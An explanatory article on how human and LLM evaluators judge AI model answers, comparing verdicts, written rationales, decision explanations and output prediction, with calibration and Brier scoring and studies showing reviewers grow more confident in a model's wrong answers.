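# Asking evaluators to explain or predict an AI model's decisions

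## The four tasks and how evaluators' judgements are scored

Checking an AI system often means judging its outputs. A doctor accepts or overrules a model's proposed diagnosis, or a paid rater marks a chatbot's reply as good or bad. Often a second large language model does the judging, and researchers call it an LLM judge. The evaluator is the person or model that judges. Developers use evaluators' judgements to decide whether a model is fit for use and to train the next model.

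In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator returns only a verdict of right or wrong. Researchers have also asked evaluators to write down their reasons, explain why the model decided as it did, answer the question themselves before seeing the model's answer, or predict what the model will do. They hope the extra work improves the evaluator's judgement, or at least makes it easier to tell how good that judgement is.

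A verdict alone is weak supervision because an evaluator can reach it in many ways. If she marks a model's answer to a yes/no medical question "correct", she may have looked the matter up, guessed, or trusted the model because it usually gets such questions right. If the model is right four times out of five, an evaluator who clicks "correct" every time without reading anything will also be right four times out of five.

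*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people who decide with AI advice, raises the same problem about two common measures, the accuracy of the final decision and the rate of agreement with the AI. Someone who merely complies with an accurate system every time scores well on both. The problem is worse when evaluators' clicks become training data, because the developer then rewards the model for whatever the evaluator accepted, including mistakes.

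### What the evaluator produces

This section follows one question through all four tasks: "Can a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, safely take ibuprofen for back pain?" The model answers no, which is correct because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding.

A *verdict rationale* is the evaluator's written reasons for her own verdict. In this example, she might write, "Correct. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and this patient's blood already clots slowly." This is medical reasoning, which she could write without knowing how the model works.

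A *decision explanation* is an account of why the model decided as it did. For example, "The model said no because of the bleeding risk" and "The model said no because it says no whenever a question names two drugs" are both decision explanations, and they fit the answer equally well. The explanation can come from the evaluator, a third party or the model itself, and a model's explanation of its own answer is called a *self-explanation*. It always matters who wrote the explanation, because an outsider is inferring causes from behaviour, while a model can produce a fluent account of its own answer that has little to do with the computation behind it. Researchers use *faithfulness* for how far an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. An evaluator can give the right verdict for good medical reasons and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

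For the third task, the evaluator *answers before seeing the model's answer*. She writes "yes" or "no" about the ibuprofen, and then the interface reveals the model's "no". Interface rules like this, which make people think before they can accept an answer, are a form of cognitive forcing. If she switches from "yes" to "no", she relied on the model, but if she wrote "no" to begin with, her agreement isn't evidence that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) says that researchers have to compare joint decisions with what people decide uninfluenced. Most researchers do this, and Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies out of 22 in which people decide first and revise afterwards.

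The last task is *predicting the model's output*, which has two versions. In forward simulation, the evaluator sees the warfarin question but not the model's answer, and predicts that answer. In counterfactual simulation, she has already seen the model answer "no", and predicts its answer when paracetamol replaces ibuprofen. The two decision explanations above lead to different predictions here. If the model is tracking the bleeding risk from ibuprofen, its answer should probably change, but if it objects to any pair of drugs, its answer should stay the same. Researchers sometimes have a language model, called a predictor model, make the predictions instead of a person.

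People set these tasks for different purposes, and what counts as success depends on the purpose. Asking a reviewer for reasons, or for her own answer first, is usually meant to improve the review as it happens, so it succeeds if she accepts fewer bad answers without rejecting many good ones. Prediction tasks mostly test whether an explanation informs people. Researchers compare how well people predict the model with and without the explanation, and the difference is the simulatability gain. Developers can also use the reasons that evaluators write to train an LLM judge or the model itself. A rationale might be useful as training data without helping the person who wrote it, or the reverse, so evidence that it works for one use doesn't show that it works for another.

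### What "prediction" can mean

An evaluator who "predicts" may be predicting the true answer, the model's output, or whether the model will be right. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these formally. For an input X, f(X) is the true answer and g(X) is the model's output. Model error, z(X), is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree.

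The paracetamol question shows the difference between the three. Doctors usually prefer paracetamol for patients on warfarin, so an evaluator who suspects that the model says no to every pair of drugs will predict that the true answer is yes, that the model will say no, and that the model will be wrong. Her answer about the medicine could easily be right even if her prediction about the model is wrong.

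When evaluators can see the model's answer to a yes/no question, judging whether that answer is correct amounts to answering the question, because anyone who knows that the model's "no" is wrong also knows that the answer is yes. With five options, an evaluator who knows that the model is wrong still has four to choose from. When the model's answer is hidden, predicting it takes knowledge of the model, and an excellent physician may have none.

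Chen and colleagues also argue from causal diagrams that an explanation can help people predict what the model will say even if they know nothing about the task, but that they need some knowledge of the task to learn from it what is true or where the model errs. For example, readers who are told that the model put great weight on the word "warfarin" may predict its next answer better, but if they have never heard of warfarin, they are no closer to knowing whether that answer is right. Success at forward simulation is therefore poor evidence that someone can catch the model's mistakes.

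### Scoring the judgements

*Accuracy* is the share of judgements that are correct. For yes/no questions, scoring the evaluator's verdict on the model's answer gives the same result as scoring the evaluator's own final answer, because rejecting one answer means choosing the other. For open questions the two scores can differ, because an evaluator can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

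The other scores require the evaluator to state how confident she is, either that the model's answer is right or that her own verdict is right. Researchers have to specify which they used.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the statements to which she assigns a probability of 0.8 are true. If only 70% are true, she is overconfident, and if 95% are, she is underconfident. Calibration has to be assessed over many statements, because one statement held at 0.7 that proves false is no evidence of a problem. If only 25 of 10,000 such statements prove true, something is badly wrong. To measure calibration, researchers group judgements into bands of similar confidence and find the gap between the average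 confidence in each band and the share that were right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) averages these gaps, weighting each band by its size, to get the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

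An evaluator can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. If she is right 76% of the time and says "76%" about everything, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for finding her mistakes. If she says "52%" whenever she is right and "51%" whenever she is wrong, she discriminates perfectly but is terribly calibrated. Psychologists call discrimination "resolution". *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) points out that calibration makes sense only when confidence and performance are on the same scale. Resolution needs no common scale, so evaluators can rate their confidence from one to five.

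The *Brier score* takes in both at once. For N judgements, with pᵢ the stated probability that judgement i is right and oᵢ equal to 1 if it was right and 0 if it was not,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) devised the score for weather forecasts. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranges from 0 to 2, while the version above ranges from 0 to 1.

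Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. An evaluator who is 70% sure and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims certainty, she can expect 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. An evaluator who cannot tell the cases apart does best by stating the overall rate every time.

*Overreliance* is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Underreliance can also be dangerous. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, and the patient may die as a result.

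The *deference baseline* is the accuracy an evaluator would reach by always accepting the model's answer. It is a harder test than many studies use. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies test only whether the person and model together do better than the person alone, and a weak evaluator with a strong model can pass that test by agreeing with everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an even stricter baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the human. This is the same as the deference baseline when the model is stronger than the human.

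### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Two evaluators, A and B, accept or reject each answer and state how confident they are in that verdict.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 16 | 6 |
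| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Stated confidence | 95% on all 100 verdicts | 90% on 60 verdicts, 55% on 40 |
| Verdicts right at that confidence | 76 of 100 | 54 of 60, 22 of 40 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.19 | 0 |
| AUC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B catches 14 of the 20 errors and A catches 4. B's confidence ratings are also useful. Of B's 24 mistaken verdicts, 18 are among the 40 that B held at 55% confidence, so a second reader would know which verdicts to check first. A reports 95% confidence in every verdict, which gives the second reader no such help.

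The Brier scores differ for two reasons, which Lichtenstein and colleagues separate using Murphy's partition. It starts with the score of someone who always states the overall rate, here 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. It then adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts an amount for sorting the verdicts into more and less reliable groups. Miscalibration adds 0.036 to A's score, and A gets no reduction for sorting. B has no miscalibration penalty, and sorting lowers B's score by 0.029.

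Both evaluators score four points below the deference baseline of 80%, which is the score for approving every answer unread. An evaluator's accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the errors she catches minus the right answers she rejects. A catches 4 errors but rejects 8 right answers, and B catches 14 but rejects 18. Beating the baseline gets harder as models improve. If the model were right 95 times in 100, an evaluator who caught all five errors would still score below the baseline once she rejected more than five right answers.

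Blind acceptance catches no errors, so its accuracy score doesn't make it good oversight. If one wrong answer can kill a patient, B is far more useful than the baseline, even with its false alarms. B may not be more useful if each rejection takes an hour of a specialist's time. Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, but in most settings where people hire evaluators, one is worse than the other.

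Evaluator A also illustrates a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in the usual definitions of underreliance and overreliance. A does worse than the model alone, which suggests that A underrelied on the model and should have deferred more often. But 16 of A's 24 mistakes were wrong answers that A accepted, which suggests overreliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by splitting the loss in two. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A rejected 12 answers and would have scored 92% if those rejections had all been of wrong answers, so telling A to trust the model more or less would not address most of the problem.

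The traditional count of overreliance, as Raees and Papangelis lay it out, includes cases where an evaluator accepts a wrong answer from the model that she would have given anyway. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the model's answer when it differs from her own. A and B never gave their own answers first, so nobody can calculate this probability for them, and some of the 16 errors that A let through may be ones A would have made unaided.

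## Giving reasons for and against the answer under review

An evaluator who has to give reasons has usually already seen the model's answer. She can look for reasons why it is right or reasons why it is wrong, and her instructions will affect which she looks for. Psychologists studied this choice decades before anyone applied their work to AI systems. Their participants mostly judged hypotheses in a laboratory or their own answers to quiz questions, so extending the findings to people who review a model's answers requires some argument.

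### The explanation effect

People who explain why something might be true become more confident that it is true. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early demonstration from 1977 by Ross, Lepper and colleagues. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. Other experimenters found the same effect with elections, sports results and people's predictions of their own performance. In one experiment the effect was still present a week later.

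Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a mechanism. To explain a hypothesis, a person temporarily assumes that it is true and asks how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how she frames the problem, interprets the evidence and looks for information. She becomes more confident in the hypothesis and less confident in the alternatives because she never considered them in the same way.

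Suppose the model in the warfarin example had wrongly answered that ibuprofen is safe. An evaluator who tries to explain why that might be right will soon think of reasons, such as that pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription and that a few days of back pain call for only a short course. Both points fit the answer "no" as well as they fit "yes", but she has no reason to notice this while she is explaining "yes".

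On Koehler's account, any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even without writing. Imagining a scenario has the same effect as explaining one. An evaluator who sympathetically follows a model's self-explanation might therefore gain confidence in much the same way as one who writes her own.

Hirt and Markman measured the size of the effect in an experiment with 307 students. The students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including two risky and two cautious answers that each had given on a test of risk-taking. The material therefore contained no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. Afterwards everyone rated the true relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7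 meaning none.

Students who had explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2, compared with 10.1 for those who had explained a positive relationship and 5.9 for those who had explained a negative one. All the groups had read the same material, but the second ended up believing that risk-takers do better and the third that they do worse. Hirt and Markman found no significant difference between the groups in how confident the students were in their ratings, so a supervisor who looked only at stated confidence could not have told that the exercise had changed the students' views.

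The experimenters had balanced the evidence so that students could find support for any conclusion. An evaluator checking a multiplication would find it much harder to talk herself into the wrong answer. The effect should matter most for answers she can't check directly, which are also the ones developers most need evaluators' help with.

### Would explaining the model's decision make people accept its mistakes?

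The explanation effect suggests a worry about decision explanations written by evaluators. If an evaluator has to say why the model decided as it did, she may talk herself into believing the model. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Explaining why an answer might be right makes people more confident that it is right.
2. An evaluator who explains why the model gave its answer will mostly write reasons why the answer is right.
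3. Writing those reasons gives her more confidence than she would have had from reading the answer and judging it.
4. The extra confidence attaches to wrong answers as well as right ones, and is large enough to change some verdicts.

If all of this holds, evaluators who write decision explanations will accept more wrong answers than evaluators who only give verdicts. This is an inference from studies in which no participants wrote down why an AI system had decided as it did. The psychologists' participants explained hypotheses or defended their own answers, and the participants in the AI experiments described below checked a model's answers.

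The firefighter experiment and others like it support the first premise well, at least where the evidence is ambiguous. The claim that evaluators will write reasons why the answer is right seems much less well supported. An evaluator might explain, for example, that the model says no to any pair of drugs, which doesn't assume that the answer is correct. According to Koehler, people become more confident in whatever they treat as true while explaining. This evaluator would be treating a claim about the model's habits as true, and coming to believe it would probably make them trust the model less.

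But an evaluator needs some experience of the model to think of an explanation like that. A pharmacist who has never used the system will probably explain its answer using what she knows about drugs and bleeding, and so end up defending it. The wording of the request probably matters too, because "Explain the model's answer" invites a defence and "What could have led the model to say this even if it is false?" does not. This is a guess, but an experimenter could easily test it by giving each wording to half of a group of evaluators.

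The premise that writing adds confidence is easier to test, because psychologists have compared people who wrote supporting reasons with people who wrote none.

### One reason for, one reason against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) wanted to know why people are overconfident about general knowledge. They suspected that people rely on the evidence for their chosen answer and neglect the evidence against it.

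In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered two sets of ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set, the volunteers chose an answer and stated a probability from 0.5 to 1 that it was right. For the second set, they first filled in a two-by-two table with all the reasons they could find for and against each option, rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, and only then chose an answer and gave a probability. They spent about three minutes on each question.

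The 68 volunteers with usable data showed the usual overconfidence without the table and were much better calibrated with it. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers to which they gave a probability of 0.9 or more. This is a problem for oversight because a second reader is least likely to check the verdicts that an evaluator is surest of.

The table had required several things at once, so Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment with 200 people to find out which requirements mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way, then 30 more under one of three instructions. Under all three, people chose an answer, then wrote one or two reasons, then stated a probability.

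| Reasons to write after choosing | People | Calibration compared with their own ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| The best reason supporting the choice | 66 | No change |
| The best reason contradicting the choice | 66 | Significantly better |
| One of each | 68 | Slightly better, not significant |

Only the instruction to write a contradicting reason made a reliable difference. The researchers took this to mean that people already think of a supporting reason when they judge whether an answer is correct. The result also counts against the idea that contradicting reasons worked by making people try harder, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

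This result challenges the premise that writing reasons adds confidence. An evaluator who already favours the model's answer may have its merits in mind, so writing them down may change little. The firefighter experiment had a different result, perhaps because those students had no answer of their own when they began to explain. If both results hold for evaluators, asking for an explanation should do the most harm to those who were undecided or suspected that the model was wrong, who are also the most likely to catch an error.

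People found contradicting reasons hard to write. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in that group from the main analysis because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant with those 11 people included.

Koriat and colleagues were surprised that calibration did not improve when people wrote one reason for their answer and one against it. The contradicting reasons often did little more than qualify the supporting ones. Calibration also did not improve when 44 new people wrote a reason for each option before choosing. A review form that asks for both strengths and weaknesses may therefore help less than one that asks only for weaknesses.

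The gains were modest in absolute terms. Across all three instructions, the miscalibration penalty in the Brier score averaged about 0.015 on the ordinary questions and 0.011 on the questions with written reasons. Taking square roots, we can estimate that the typical gap between stated probability and actual success fell from roughly 12 percentage points to 10. The contradicting group must have gained more than this average, since the supporting group gained nothing.

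The first experiment also found that even after people had written reasons against their answers, they relied on the reasons in favour to decide which answers to be surest of. Their confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason in favour of the chosen answer (0.66) but not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to produce contradicting reasons lowers confidence in general. This helps an overconfident evaluator's calibration, but it does little to improve discrimination if her confidence falls as much when she is right as when she is wrong.

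### Later attempts, and explaining the alternatives

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992) had difficulty replicating the 1980 findings, according to *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007), which still calls the findings promising. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked some of 481 American lawyers to write down why they might miss their own goals for cases heading to trial. The lawyers as a whole were overconfident, and writing down reasons did not improve their calibration.

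Researchers also disagree about whether quiz overconfidence comes from one-sided thinking. Experimenters may choose too many trick questions, or people may make random errors when they report their confidence. Someone whose private sense of certainty is perfectly calibrated might report it a little too high or too low at random. Her reports of 95% will then include many cases where she privately felt 85% sure, so she will look overconfident at the top of the scale even though she neglected no evidence. If random error explained all of the overconfidence, asking people for a reason against their answer could not help by reminding them of evidence they had neglected.

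Sieck and colleagues think one-sided thinking does contribute, but they describe it differently. On their account, people quickly sense which option is more familiar, then build an explanation of why that option is true and hardly think about the other. Asking for reasons against the favourite doesn't fix this, because people don't store their knowledge as lists of reasons for and against. It may even backfire, because someone who struggles to think of anything against her favourite can take the struggle as a sign that the favourite is right.

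The proposed remedy is to have people explain the neglected option as if it were true. In the second experiment, 141 students answered 30 questions about personal finance, each with two options. One group chose an answer and stated their confidence in the usual way. Another group chose an answer and then saw each option alone. For each one, they were asked to assume it was true, type an answer to "Why is this option true?", and give the probability that it really was. A third group did the same without writing explanations.

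The students who judged the options separately didn't have to make the two probabilities add up to 100%, so the researchers calculated confidence by dividing the probability for the chosen option by the sum of both. For example, a student who gave 80% to her choice and 40% to the other option would have a confidence of 80/120, or 67%.

The students who wrote explanations were the least overconfident, and on some questions they were underconfident. They answered no more questions correctly than the students who worked in the usual way. In effect, the researchers had applied the explanation effect to both options at once. Explaining each option made it look plausible, and seeing the alternative as plausible lowered students' confidence in the option they favoured.

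Explaining a second possibility also worked in the firefighter experiment. Some students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their groups' average ratings ran from 8.2 to 8.9, and none of these groups differed reliably from the students who had explained nothing. The second explanation didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Explaining a positive relationship and then why there might be no relationship worked as well as explaining a positive one and then a negative one. Hirt and Markman found that students who wrote two explanations often mentioned relationships nobody had told them to explain, so writing the second explanation seems to have led them to consider other possibilities too.

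An evaluator of open-ended answers could therefore explain any serious alternative, which is useful because an essay or a treatment plan has no single opposite. In Hirt and Markman's third study, however, explaining an alternative helped only when people found it plausible. A reviewer who explains an absurd alternative just to meet the requirement is unlikely to benefit much.

Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave people an open-ended case about employee theft at a burger chain, with no list of possible answers. Writing several explanations made people more willing to delay action and look for more information, but people who already had several good explanations sometimes felt they needed no more data. Similarly, an evaluator who has written two thoughtful paragraphs about a model's report may feel that she has checked it, even if she hasn't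 opened any of its sources.

### Reasons for and against an AI model's answers

In all of these experiments, people judged possibilities that they had read on a question sheet or thought of themselves. A model's answer differs because people may also know the model's reputation. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people know that the model is usually right. They study scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise models that know more than they do.

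In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model about difficult problems did better than the model alone or people working without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. If this questioning explained their success, asking for the reasons behind an answer would seem a good way to catch errors.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. A second dataset, which Bowman's team had collected with a stronger model, had the same pattern. On QuALITY, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, the number of messages made no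 difference.

We would expect the MMLU pattern if people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. People who do this can score higher than the model without any skill at judging arguments. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions in every subject, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions. If she answers those herself and copies the model on the rest, she will score 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76%. Her advantage disappears once the model has learned the facts she knows.

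The transcripts don't prove that people did this. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so long conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if talking helped. But the reanalysis removes the main reason to think cross-examination produced the gains.

For their own first experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer with a probability, then chatted freely with GPT-3.5, and then revised their answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments written by a language model,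 one for each answer.

Participants who read no arguments got 69% of their final answers right, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who read both arguments got 73% right, not significantly different from the model. Reading the arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall, and neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the same paper, reports, however, that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong. It found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. Reading both sides also made people more cautious. After the chat, they had typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for people who hadn't read the arguments.

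This is the closest the AI experiments come to the psychologists' work on explaining both options, and the result agrees with theirs. It calls for some caution because the researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong. The researchers had planned to test whether the arguments would help people move towards the model's answer more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they found no effect.

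The arguments made participants' Brier scores worse, from 0.33 to 0.38. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's success rate. The model was right three times out of four, so people who confidently deferred to it scored well, and the arguments made people hesitate over many correct answers. The same hesitation might have improved scores with a weaker model. An overseer who mainly wants to catch errors might accept the worse score.

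The second experiment gave people more time and better ways to check the answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. The freelancers gave an initial probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a final one. Half of them also received six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

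The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it got 73% right, those without it got 74%, and the model alone got 75%. Legal and medical specialists and a Lojban expert reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The researchers also had ten other people do the research without seeing any AI answer. These people averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but GPT-4's answers evidently gave the average freelancer little advantage.

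On average, the online research roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer. It also raised their confidence in the model's answer, both when that answer was right and when it was wrong. Confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research did help people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. But after spending 20 minutes trying to verify a wrong answer, the average person was more convinced of it.

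Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable. Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. But the searchers were laypeople with 20 minutes, and most of the suggested questions didn't help. A search like that will often find nothing wrong with a wrong answer, so finding nothing should have raised their confidence only slightly. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the last 39 freelancers, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

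The result fits the premise that people gain confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. They become surer of a model's mistakes while they gather reasons, even when their task is to check the answer rather than defend it. But the experiment had no group that read the answer and then spent the 20 minutes on something else, and nobody had to write a decision explanation before giving a verdict, so we can't tell from it how many verdicts such an explanation would change.

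### When the attempt to explain fails

One reply to this worry is that trying to explain a wrong answer may alert an evaluator to the error, because she may find that she can't explain it. For example, an evaluator who tries to say why ibuprofen is safe with warfarin might remember that both drugs promote bleeding.

Some of the evidence supports this. The plausibility of the alternative mattered in Hirt and Markman's third study, which it wouldn't have if people gained confidence from any explanation. People evidently notice when an explanation is hard to construct. Probing also exposed some mistakes in the first experiment with the AI model. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's direct answer to the question had been wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that in 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict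 itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. In another 20, the model had simply argued for the right answer this time.

The model had been wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and those 72 conversations are among them, so people still failed to reach the right answer more than 60% of the time. They could also keep questioning the model until it contradicted itself. A more capable model may defend a wrong answer consistently, and evaluators can't question a written answer to draw out contradictions.

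The freelancers' own summaries are stronger evidence against the reply, because they describe failed attempts that didn't expose the model's errors. One freelancer wrote that the research hadn't brought them close to answering a legal question, and accepted the AI's answer because it was usually right. Another found nothing that disputed the model's answer and concluded that it must be correct. Both were more confident after the research, though the model was wrong in both cases. People who can't follow an answer can blame either the answer or their own ignorance, and a person with no legal training who is checking a model with a good record has good reason to blame the latter.

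An evaluator may not notice that her explanation has failed. Sieck and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how detailed and complete their explanations are. The researchers assume that in a quiz almost any explanation will satisfy the person who gives it. An evaluator of a language model often also has the model's own reasoning on the screen, and she can paraphrase it into a respectable explanation even if she hasn't understood it.

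A supervisor could tell evaluators to reject any answer they can't explain without the model's help. In the freelancers' experiment, this rule would have caught some of the 12 wrong answers. It would probably also have excluded many of the 36 right ones, since most of the freelancers knew little about surgery and nothing about Lojban.

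## Written justifications from human raters

Researchers and companies that hire people to rate thousands of items sometimes require a written justification with every rating. They have three reasons to expect this to improve the ratings. Raters have to look for evidence, careless work is easier to spot because defending a random rating takes some thought, and a second reader can check the justification. The explanation effect could offset these benefits if a rater chooses the wrong verdict and then convinces herself it is right by justifying it.

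### When writing reasons helps the rater

Psychologists have found that giving reasons helps people with some tasks and hurts them on others. People get better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they have to give a reason for each move. But people who describe a face they have seen get worse at recognising it. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) proposes one explanation for both results. Having to justify a judgement makes people search for information, and whatever they put into words then counts for more in the judgement. This helps when the features that matter are easy to describe, but when they are hard to describe, people write about less important features and give those too much weight.

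The researchers tested this idea by asking students to rate how well pairs of stories matched. In one story, a hawk gives some feathers to a hunter, who promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a good analogy to it, a country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. A superficial match has a bird and a hunter, but the hunter breaks his promise and shoots the bird. Students who wrote reasons before rating the pairs gave higher ratings than students who did not, and they were worse at telling real analogies from superficial matches. Writing "both stories have a bird and a hunter" is much easier than describing a shared chain of causes.

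If this account is right, requiring a written rationale should help a rater check a chatbot's answer for a wrong date or a missing source, since she can point to either, but it could make her worse at judging whether an essay is well organised.

### Copying out the evidence

Judging whether a web page is relevant to a search is a favourable case for written reasons, because the evidence is usually on the page. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had 700 pages rated by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read a search query with a description of what the searcher wanted, then chose one of four ratings from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". They did only this in the standard version of the task, while in the rationale version they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support the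 rating. About a tenth of the time they typed a set phrase instead, because the page had no suitable text.

Anyone could take part, and workers earned five cents per page in both versions. Five workers rated each page in each version. Including a third version, in which people reviewed each other's ratings, there were about 10,000 judgements. The researchers measured accuracy against official judgements from TREC, a long-running American programme for testing search engines. The figures below treat every rating as either "relevant" or "not relevant".

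| Who rated each page | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One worker, rating only | 65% |
| One worker, rating and passage | 80% |
| One worker with a passage, then one reviewer | 85% |
| Five workers, ratings only | 86% |
| Five workers, ratings and passages | 92% |
| Five workers, after discarding ratings whose passages had little overlap | 96% |
| One worker with a passage, then four reviewers | 96% |

*The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

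Asking for a passage raised a single worker's accuracy by 15 points. Nobody used the passages to get that result, so the gain must have come from the requirement itself, but it's unclear from the experiment whether it made honest workers search harder or stopped careless ones from clicking at random. Carelessness probably explains part of it. Since 54% of the pages were relevant, someone who clicked "relevant" every time would have scored 54%, not far below the 65% that workers achieved without passages. The researchers also deliberately didn't screen out bad workers. Trained raters who already read every page would probably gain less.

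Having to supply a supporting passage added almost no time for experienced workers. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a passage and 27 without. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people look for supporting text anyway, and that the rationale task only requires them to show it. But these workers were only 8% of the total, although they did about half of the work. They also took longer to reach full speed when they had to supply passages.

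### Giving a second reader something to check

In the two-stage version, a reviewer saw the first worker's rating and passage, then confirmed or changed the rating and explained why. One worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but had copied a passage saying that all the dogs listed needed a new home. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the rating to "definitely relevant". From the rating alone, the reviewer could not have told an accidental click from a considered opinion.

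One worker and one reviewer together were about as accurate as five people who gave only ratings. The first workers were right 78% of the time, and a single reviewer raised this to 85%, which amounts to fixing about a third of the errors, net of any new ones. The researchers also report that reviewers fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none, but that would bring accuracy to 96%, which they reached only by combining four reviewers.

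We can't tell how much the passages contributed to this, because no reviewer saw a rating without one. A reviewer who saw only the rating might have caught many of the same errors by reading the page. Reviewers also had to write their own reasons, which may have made them more careful.

In the team's pilot study, the workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official TREC judgements for the same pages. With no recorded reasons to consult, the researcher studied the official judgements closely but never found out why they differed. The team gave up on that set of pages and used another for the main experiment.

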